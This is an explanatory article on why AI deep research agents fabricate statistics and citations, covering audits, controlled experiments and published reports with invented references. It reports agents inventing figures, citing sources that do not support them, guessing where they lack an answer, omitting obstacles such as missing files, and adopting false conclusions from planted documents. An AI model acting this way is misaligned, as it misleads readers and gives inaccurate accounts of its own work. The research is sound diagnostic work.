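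A citation check could catch all three errors but not show what caused them. In the computing cluster example, the orchestrator's vaguer wording also made the fabrication harder to notice by removing the false commands that a reader could have tried.

### TrajectoryKit's precise statistics

About 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's reports were hallucinations, compared with 31% for AI-Q and 11% for MS-Agent. When Hirsch and colleagues read its output, they repeatedly found that the orchestrator had made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it.

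Yet TrajectoryKit ranked third among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, with a quality score competitive with MS-Agent's. This is possible because the benchmark by Du and colleagues measures quality and citations separately. The quality score covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, according to Nvidia's documentation. It has no separate component for whether cited sources contain the claims attributed to them, and an invented statistic can make a report seem more thorough and insightful. Anyone who chooses a system by its quality score alone could pick one whose citations almost never support its claims.

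Hirsch and colleagues suspect TrajectoryKit's model is the cause. All its agents run on gpt-oss-20b, a small model, while AI-Q and MS-Agent use larger GPT-5 models for their orchestrators. In those two systems, the agents with weaker models also hallucinated more. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher agents, which run on a small Nvidia model, but 31% of those by its orchestrator.

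But the systems also differ in other ways. TrajectoryKit's researchers don't mark which source supports which sentence, so its orchestrator has to work out the citations itself. That could explain why it cites the wrong sources, but not why its reports contain statistics found in none of its inputs. The orchestrator also replaces the whole draft each time it revises, which gives it more chances to introduce errors. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation rests on observation. To test it, they would have to run the same system with the same model in every role.

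### Why neither study establishes a cause

Both studies found that agents often invent content while condensing what they have read, before they write the report. Both also found many claims that the system had support for but cited incorrectly or not at all. Hirsch and colleagues think that a stronger model changes which errors dominate, whereas Zhan and colleagues found that a stronger model left the patterns they measured almost unchanged. Both could be true, because the first result concerns the type of error and the second concerns which evidence an agent uses.

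Neither study shows that a particular early error caused a particular failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can establish this by reading a finished log, because the error may have occurred in the same run as the failure without causing it. An agent that wrongly noted that planted roofs cool only the top floor might have written the same faulty report without the note, if the error was already in its model.

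To test whether a note caused a false claim in the report, a researcher could save the run just after the agent wrote the note and make two copies, one with the original note and one with a corrected version. The researcher would then continue each copy several times and compare the reports. If the false claim appeared in most reports from the unaltered copy and few from the corrected one, the note probably caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method in which a program regenerates one step of a run many times and measures how the outcomes change. So far, its developer has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

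A restored run can differ from the original if the saved files leave out part of its state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, or at 20 when simulated tool failures were more frequent. The saved files had left out the position in a sequence of random numbers. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

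A deep research agent's language model varies in its output, and the web changes between runs, so a researcher would need to continue each copy of the run many times, preferably using a stored set of pages. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial agent unless the company lets them save and restore a run.

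## What experiments show about why agents with search still fabricate

Researchers can test why agents write unsupported claims by changing one condition, such as the number of searches or the documents available, and seeing whether the errors change.

There are four main explanations. Each could account for the invented 14% saving in the report on planted roofs:

| Explanation | How the 14% would arise | What it predicts |
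|---|---|---|
| Overload | The agent has read 40 pages and mixes up their figures | Errors increase with the number of sources, even if the right page is among them |
| Memory | The agent recalls a figure from training, then attaches a page that seems to fit | Searches look for confirmation, and many unsupported claims are true |
| Gaps | The page with the figure did not load, but the report needs one | Errors cluster where pages are missing or cut short |
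| Incentives | Training rewarded complete-looking answers over "no figure found" | Errors decrease when wrong answers cost points |

The explanations are compatible. A missing page may create a gap, the model may fill it from memory, and its training may explain why it didn't report the gap.

An agent can also repeat a false statement it found in a source. That isn't fabrication, but several experiments on the reliability of deep research concern this kind of error.

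### More searching, fewer supported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* has the most direct test of overload. Onweller and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as research agents with seven limits on the number of tool calls, then checked the citations in the usual way.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
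| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The cited pages supported fewer of the sentences that cited them, even as more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic at every limit.

The paper's abstract gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", meaning percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points (79% of its starting score) and Claude by 22 (28%), so the average describes neither model well.

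The results for GPT-5.4 do not fit well with information overload, which is how Onweller and colleagues explain the decline. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 tool calls, and another third came between 100 and 150. Its score fell by only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls, although the volume of material grew greatly over that range. Claude's decline was more gradual and had mostly ended by 50 calls.

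### What else could explain the decline

The paper applies each citation to the uncited sentences before it, which could produce much of this pattern even without any overload. Suppose an agent with two tool calls writes ten sentences, each with its own citation, and the cited pages support eight of them. It scores 80%. With 150 calls, it writes 60 sentences but cites a source only after every fifth one. If each source supports only the sentence just before it, the agent scores 12 out of 60, or 20%, without having misread any pages. The links would still work and the pages would be on topic.

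The paper doesn't report answer length or citation count at each limit, so readers can't tell how much of the decline comes from this rule.

It doesn't give the number of claims behind each percentage either. The smallest counts that would produce the published figures are:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 5 |
| 150 | 20 of 120 | 11 of 19 |

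The real counts could be multiples of these. But if Claude's first score is based on five claims, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 38% to 96%, and chance alone could explain its decline between the two limits. GPT-5.4's decline would be too large for chance to explain even with the smallest counts, if its claims were independent. But claims in the same report aren't fully independent, since one misread page can make several of them wrong.

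In the same paper's main benchmark, leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any limit of 10 or more in the search-depth experiment. The choice of questions, or some other difference between the two tests, evidently affects scores too.

Finally, an agent with more material may try to cover more, including harder points. The share of its claims that are supported may then fall even as the number of supported claims rises. GPT-5.4 made at least 11 supported claims with 2 tool calls and at least 54 with 50.

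The experiment therefore gives good evidence that GPT-5.4's citation scores fall when it searches more, and weaker evidence that Claude's do. It doesn't establish that the models were overwhelmed. A better test would keep the report's length and the pages that support it constant, vary the number of other pages, and check each citation only against the sentence it's attached to.

### Searches that start from a remembered answer

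*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents use the web to find answers or to confirm ones they already have. The researchers first tested six models without tools on questions from BrowseComp, which are supposed to require many steps of web browsing. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory, where a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

Next, the researchers let the models search a fixed library of documents from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than they had without search. The average share of questions they solved fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's share fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

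Researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. When the agents did retrieve evidence for the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

The paper's term for this pattern is "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning that the agent guesses an answer from memory and then searches for support. The query analysis is consistent with this, but human researchers also search for things nobody has mentioned yet, and doing so on a good hunch is not a fault.

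The results with the supporting documents removed fit this explanation less well. If the agents had trusted their memories, they would have kept their remembered answers when the search found no support, but they gave up most of them. The library still contained documents that looked relevant but did not support the answer, and these may have misled the agents. Some agents may also have declined to answer because they had no evidence, which would count as a failure in this test but would be the right choice in a cited report. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to report how many of the failures were wrong answers and how many were refusals to answer.

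The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, each of the 11 models tested solved less than 2% of them. With search, the models solved between 28% and 43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem inherently harder.

The abstract reports a drop of 25–40 points, but the published scores show drops of 14 to 36. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop and rose from last place to sixth. A model's rank on the older test therefore depends partly on how much information it retained from training.

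This habit could easily lead to bad citations. An agent that remembers that planted roofs last longer might cite a roofing company's page without checking that it gives a lifespan. It would also fit the citation audits, in which many unsupported claims seemed to be true. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* mentions a similar result from a Peking University test, in which leading models often answered questions about documents correctly but cited the wrong source. Relying on memory would also explain why all the dead links from some search-augmented models in the link audit appeared to be invented.

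*LiveBrowseComp* shows that an agent's memory influences its search. Because it scored short answers rather than cited reports, it does not show how often an agent writes a sentence from memory and finds a source for it afterwards.

### Missing pages and short extracts

Most of the evidence that agents fill gaps comes from individual cases. Perplexity's agent generated chapters on corrosion research after it failed to reach the databases it needed, and OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. These cases show what an agent can do after it meets an obstacle, but not whether it would have written something more reliable if the obstacle hadn't been there.

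One small experiment comes closer. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a model small enough to run on a personal device wrote cited reports from either short or longer extracts of its sources. The table shows the share of cited claims that the cited source supported:

| Sources given to the model | Short extracts | Longer extracts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those its own search found | 45% | 58% |
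| The correct ones, chosen in advance | 37% | 58% |

Having the correct sources made no difference to the score when the extracts were longer, and the score was lower when the extracts were short. The score depended on how much of each source the model saw. This supports the idea that agents guess at the parts of a page they haven't read. It also counts against the simplest overload explanation, that any additional text makes errors more likely. More text from the same page seems to help, though text from many more pages may not.

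Even with the longer extracts, the sources did not support 42% of the cited claims, so short extracts can't be the only cause. Small models make more mistakes in general, and the benefit of longer extracts could be different for the large models behind commercial products.

Hirsch and colleagues found that an orchestrator often has support for a statement but drops the citation, so some apparent gaps in the evidence are only missing citations. To test properly whether agents fabricate to fill real gaps, researchers could block one important page in half of an agent's runs, then count how often the agent invents the missing content, leaves it out or says that it is missing.

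### Scoring that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why a model might output an invented answer instead of "I don't know." It covers how false statements arise in the first stage of training and why later training doesn't remove them.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They derive such limits from a general relationship:

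error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when judging whether a statement is valid

The second rate comes from a hypothetical test in which a model judges whether statements are valid, when half are valid and half are random errors. Any model that generates text can take this test by accepting statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones in this test must sometimes generate false ones. The full formula also subtracts two terms, which are small when there are many more possible errors than valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

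Nobody can deduce a paper's title from its author's name, any more than they can deduce the author's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked three models without web search for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

The second part of the argument is that grading can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and none for admitting its doubt. Guessing is therefore the better strategy, however unsure the model is.

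A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* sure, the penalty should be:

penalty = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain, which scores 0. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

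Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts. The argument is that companies train their models to do well on these benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that models learn this preference.

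Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting failure when the search fails. But this argument is harder to apply to long reports, which graders don't mark simply as right or wrong. Some report benchmarks reward completeness and give no credit for disclosing a problem, while others, such as Perplexity's *DRACO*, deduct points for unsupported claims.

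### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with questions that models answer from memory, without doing any research. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15, its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 30 questions it didn't get right. The rate doesn't measure how often the model is wrong overall, which here is 15%.

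In November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October, so the rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again.

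The same test shows how much the choice of grading can matter. The company publishes both the share of right answers and a net score, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one. From these it is possible to work out roughly how two leading models behaved:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

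Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first when only right answers count, but Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it for first place when wrong answers lose points. A company that trained its models only to get more right answers would have no reason to discourage guessing.

The large differences between strong models suggest that a model doesn't have to guess when it lacks an answer, and that developers can influence whether it does. They don't show that grading caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy earns the most points, but they don't compare the same model trained under two grading rules. A model that guesses when it can't search might guess less when it can, so these rates can't be used as estimates of fabrication in research reports.

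### False conclusions that come from a source

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent comes across a credible-looking document with a false conclusion. Two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were tested on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, each with three different language models. A report counted as a failure if it endorsed the false conclusion, but not if it only mentioned or refuted it.

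When one misleading document was among the available sources, an average of 54.7% of the reports reached the false conclusion, compared with none when it was absent. The 0% is unsurprising because an agent is very unlikely to arrive at one particular falsehood by chance, and those reports may still have contained other errors.

Further documents made little difference: the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered either, but its timing and appearance did:

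| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---:|
| Document present before the research began | 40.5% |
| Document arrived during the research | 44.2% |
| Document arrived just before the final writing | 85.5% |
| Written like a scientific paper | 61.0% |
| Written like a blog post | 53.0% |
| Written like a news article | 44.0% |
| Written like a social media post | 37.5% |

The effect of timing suggests that further research sometimes corrects or displaces a false claim, and that the writing stage does little to keep one out of the report. It also suggests that the preference for early evidence, which Zhan and colleagues observed in research logs, does not always hold. If agents always gave priority to what they read first, the latest document should have had the least influence.

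Google's commercial agent also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of its reports with one document and 54% with three. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than an unknown web page.

All three language models in the open-source agents had correctly identified each of the documents as false when they checked it separately, but they often failed to do so during a long research task.

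*DRNOISE* found the same gap between ability and behavior with questions that have one definite answer. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, but an agent can work it out by combining certificates and delivery records. The misleading version of the task keeps the same records and adds one summary that names the wrong supplier.

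| Model | Correct without the summary | Correct with the summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The first four models switched to the planted answer on 73–98% of the tasks they had previously solved. Qwen3-32B lost few points only because it had solved few tasks.

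Judging by its logs, GPT-5.4 seems to have stopped searching early when the false summary was present. It retrieved at least one true record in all 100 tasks, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 with the false summary. The share of tasks in which it found enough records to work out the answer fell from 45% to 16%.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the original records, it solved all 100 tasks, and it solved 91 when they also included the false summary. The model could therefore handle the roughly 16 records in each task. In this test, errors increased as the agent searched less, whereas in the search-depth experiment they increased as it searched more. These results are compatible because an agent that stops early may miss the evidence that refutes an answer, and one that continues for 150 tool calls may write more sentences than its sources support.

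### Which causes have experimental support

The experiments differ in whether they changed the supposed cause, and in whether they then measured support for cited claims. Only two did both:

| Cause | Did researchers vary it? | Did they check cited claims? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Yes, through the limit on tool calls | Yes | Good evidence of a decline in one model, but not that overload caused it |
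| Memory | Partly, by removing tools or documents | No | Good evidence that memory steers searches, little on how it affects citations |
| Gaps | Yes, through the length of extracts | Yes | Direct support, but from one small model |
| Incentives | No | No | A sound argument without a test on reports |
| Misleading sources | Yes, by adding a document | No, they checked conclusions | Strong evidence, but for false conclusions and not for fabrication |

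Of the four explanations for fabrication, the gap explanation has the cleanest support, although the effect was moderate. Incentives have the least experimental support, but they explain why an agent writes down an unsupported claim instead of saying that it found nothing. Overload, memory and gaps can explain only why the agent lacks support for the claim.

One experiment could separate several of these causes. Researchers could give an agent a fixed library of pages about green roofs and ask how much the roofs save on cooling. The page with the figure would be complete in some runs, shortened in others, and missing in the rest. The researchers would also vary the number of other pages and ask the model for the figure beforehand, without search. If wrong figures became more common as the library grew, even with the complete page present, that would be evidence of overload. If they appeared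 mainly when the page was shortened or missing, missing information would be the more likely cause. If they matched the model's earlier answer, they probably came from memory. To test incentives, the researchers would need two copies of the model, only one of which had been penalized for wrong answers during training.

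## Fabricated references found in published reports and papers

Consultants, governments and scientists have also published documents with fabricated references that nobody caught before publication. These cases rarely show which AI tool made the errors, and they can't show how often a tool makes them, because nobody knows how many similar documents contain no fabricated references. No public evidence traces any of the cases below to a particular deep research agent.

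### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte's final report came out in July 2025. On August 22 a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed in it, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

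Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. One of them appeared on five pages. An article credited to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. A fourth reference gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte cited the article to support a point about modular software design, but it argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). The story identified the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University.

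In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said it had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Staff gave the tools a source list and draft citations to complete in a set style, and also used them to shorten a summary of a court case. Neither task involved research, so the incident isn't direct evidence about deep research agents, although some of those also add citations after the research has ended. Deloitte doesn't explain in the letter how the tools cited books that don't exist when they had the complete source list.

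The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the citation errors, and demanded the final payment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee. It issued a corrected report on September 26 and maintained that the errors did not affect the report's findings.

Deloitte's accounts of its own checking differ. In its letter to the finance department, Deloitte said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some of the errors. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

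### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations in June 2026. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and checks citations, so it benefits from publicity about fake ones, but it published its verdict on every citation so readers can judge the evidence themselves.

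Only five citations were accurate. Another 28 probably referred to real sources but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero therefore didn't establish that KPMG had cited any work that never existed. It still called 16 of the 28 hallucinations, because its definition includes paraphrased titles and false authors. For example, the report credited an article about the clothing company Uniqlo to Uniqlo itself. A hurried person could make that mistake once, but GPTZero argues that a person wouldn't do so throughout a list.

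GPTZero also checked whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the report's claims. This table combines its two sets of verdicts:

| Citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled, with a likely source | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, so correcting the garbled titles would not have repaired the report. Five accurate citations are too few to compare with the garbled ones.

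Many of the unsupported claims were about AI agents that the cited sources never mentioned. The report described a Japanese railway's use of AI agents and apparently cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The "agents" in a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were people.

GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool exaggerated what it found. If so, the case would resemble OPPO's benchmark, where demanding prompts seemed to encourage fabrication. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

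The strongest evidence against the report comes from the organizations it described. UBS told the Financial Times that the claims about it were "factually incorrect", according to the International Accounting Bulletin. Swiss Federal Railways called its entry "not accurate" and Transport for London called its own "misleading". These objections don't depend on GPTZero's software. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that the tool was more than 99% accurate, but its article on KPMG says the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations and produces more false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online.

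City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that KPMG had removed the report and said it was reviewing the circumstances of its publication. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. A deep research agent that repeated one of the false claims and cited KPMG would pass a citation check.

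### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa published a draft national policy on AI for public comment on April 10, 2026, and withdrew it 16 days later, after the news outlet News24 exposed fictitious academic references in it. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, told Parliament that the problem involved up to six references and that his department learned of it from the press, iAfrica reported. If both figures are right, the policy had at most about 60 academic references, which one person could look up in a day.

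Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). This is an inference from the references, and no public account seems to identify the tool. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reported that the department had suspended two officials and begun setting up an expert panel and new controls on AI. The department planned to publish a revised draft for comment in January 2027.

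That month, South Africa's home affairs department also found AI hallucinations in the references of a white paper on citizenship and immigration, and suspended two officials over them, according to TechCentral (2026). The national cabinet had approved both documents, so several stages of official review had missed the errors.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common invented references are in scientific papers by checking 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. The rest were a 10% sample of recent biomedical articles in PubMed Central.

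The audit looked for titles that don't exist, in four steps:

1. A program searched for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a close match for 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, since it had misread some of them, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
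4. It looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a title if it found a clear match or if several papers cited the same title.

Some real references still have no match, because of formatting errors or because the databases don't include them. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this by using the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. If 1% of references had no match in those years and 1.4% have none now, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI. This method estimates how many references are invented but can't identify which ones.

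The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. It rose in 2023, climbed fastest from mid-2024, and was still rising when the data ended. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Papers checked | Invented references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
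| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 in these collections contain 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trends continued to December. The estimate can't be as exact as it looks, because almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.

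The evidence linking invented references to AI is indirect but fairly strong. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references, as did fields where such writing was more common. The paper also suggests that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. Deep research agents can't have started the rise, because the first major one appeared in December 2024. They may have contributed later, but the audit can't distinguish their references from those of ordinary chatbots.

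The rates also can't be compared with the share of links that agents invent in laboratory tests. The audit's totals include references that people found for themselves, and authors presumably deleted some of the invented ones before publishing.

Most of the affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to 10% of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. A separate study described by Fortune (2026) likewise found that the vast majority of affected papers had only one or two fabricated citations. A quick check will usually miss these. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

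Moderation and peer review miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all invented references got past the moderators. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and they estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

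### What the audit misses

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and it probably is. The program tolerates misspelled titles and mostly ignores other details, so a real title with invented authors would usually pass. The Google Scholar step may also lead the program to accept a nonexistent title as real if several papers have copied it. The audit found a growing number of titles that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

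The estimate could also be too high, because the method assumes that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at their earlier level. If authors have started to cite more works that the databases don't cover, the method would count some of those works as invented.

The largest omission is real references cited for claims they don't support. If Deloitte had given Carney's article its correct title, the reference would have passed the audit even though the article argued for something else. Zhao and colleagues believe this fault is more common than invented titles, but they didn't measure it. Jeong's test of AI models' biomedical citations showed the same pattern, but it can't be used to estimate the ratio of the two faults in published papers, because human authors also misdescribe sources.

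Step 2 also excludes most sources like those KPMG cited, such as press releases and company web pages. Reports by deep research agents rely heavily on web pages, and there is no comparable index to look them up in.

### Which cases come to light

The published cases are a biased sample of all faulty documents, because a case usually becomes public when the references are easy to look up and someone has a reason to check them.

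Deloitte cited invented books with an author, a publisher, a year and page numbers, and the supposed author could confirm that she hadn't written them. KPMG's endnotes were much harder to disprove. One reads "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025", which is too vague to match to a source or to show that no source exists. Vague citations therefore make fabrication harder to detect, and a publisher that gives full references may appear to have more errors than one that doesn't.

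The people who found the errors also had particular reasons to look. Rudge studies welfare law, the subject of Deloitte's report. GPTZero sells software, and it investigated KPMG's report after an automated search had flagged it, so the result doesn't show what a typical consulting report is like. Fake references in a government's AI policy make an obvious news story.

Courts provide an even stronger incentive to look for errors, since opposing lawyers gain from finding them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* notes that legal errors are comparatively easy to track because proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions. Fortune described a project that used to find two or three legal cases with AI hallucinations a month and now finds about five a day. Some of that increase could come from closer checking. Lawsuits can also expose fabricated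 citations in government documents. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis by the small news site Crosscheck, reports that a US federal judge found that a federal policy on teen pregnancy rested on citations that don't exist.

Faults that are easier to detect are more likely to become public. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides faulty legal citations into five types. A database lookup can catch two of them, nonexistent cases and mismatched names. The other three, which include altered quotations and real cases cited for the wrong point, require someone to read the judgment. Invented references are therefore likely to make up most of the publicly known faults, even if misused real ones are more common. Faults in internal memos and private research may never become public because outsiders don't see them.

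## Remedies that have been tested

Broken links are the easiest fault to detect and to fix. Remedies for lost citations and unsupported claims have smaller or less certain effects, and there is little evidence on how to stop an agent from overstating its search.

### Dead and invented links

Urlhealth, the tool that Rao and colleagues released with their link audit, can also help a model correct its own links. The model calls the tool while answering a question and replaces the links that fail. The tool looks up missing pages in the Wayback Machine, as the audit did, but labels blocks, timeouts and other unclear errors "unknown".

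Rao and colleagues gave the tool to three search-augmented models and asked them 435 questions from ExpertQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could check links as they wrote, while Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them in a separate step after drafting its answer.

| Model | Non-working links without the tool | With the tool | Unknown, with the tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
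| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low because they leave out links whose status was unknown. When the team opened a sample of these links in a browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, between 1% and 3% of each model's links would still not work. As in the main audit, the check would also miss an invented address on a site that blocks programs.

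The paper's own figures don't quite agree either. In one breakdown, the paper classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely invented, three times the final rate for all its non-working links. The breakdown covers every link the model proposed, so it may include some that the model later dropped.

GPT-5.1 proposed 11 links per question in this experiment. It had 46 per question in the main audit, which took links from the records of the model's search tool. The "before" and "after" figures may therefore describe rather different sets of links.

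The tool's effectiveness also depends on the model's ability to use it. In a preliminary test with the small model GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still didn't work. The model called the tool but kept repeating links the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A program could delete flagged links without relying on the model, although that would leave some sentences without a source.

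Rao and colleagues suggest that developers could instead let a model cite only addresses it has visited. This would prevent invented addresses, but the team didn't test it. They also didn't test urlhealth with a deep research agent, which may collect its links long before it writes the report.

### Working links to the wrong pages

Replacing a dead link can make a report worse. If urlhealth flags the link to Okafor and Lind's nonexistent paper on private homes, the agent might search again and substitute a real article about planted roofs and storm water. The new link works, but the article contains nothing about the temperature of private homes, and there is no longer a dead link to make readers doubt the citation. Rao and colleagues measured whether the final links worked, not whether the pages supported the claims.

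*BizSage* (2026) found that a system can cite almost no invented works and still cite many irrelevant ones. Its developers built a system for business research and compared it with others on writing literature surveys. They looked up every reference in 20 surveys per system and had people review the ones without a match. BizSage had no invented references among 894, and a competitor, InternAgent-1.5, had only five. But about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields, which a tool that checks only whether a work exists would not have caught.

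### Lost and wrong citations

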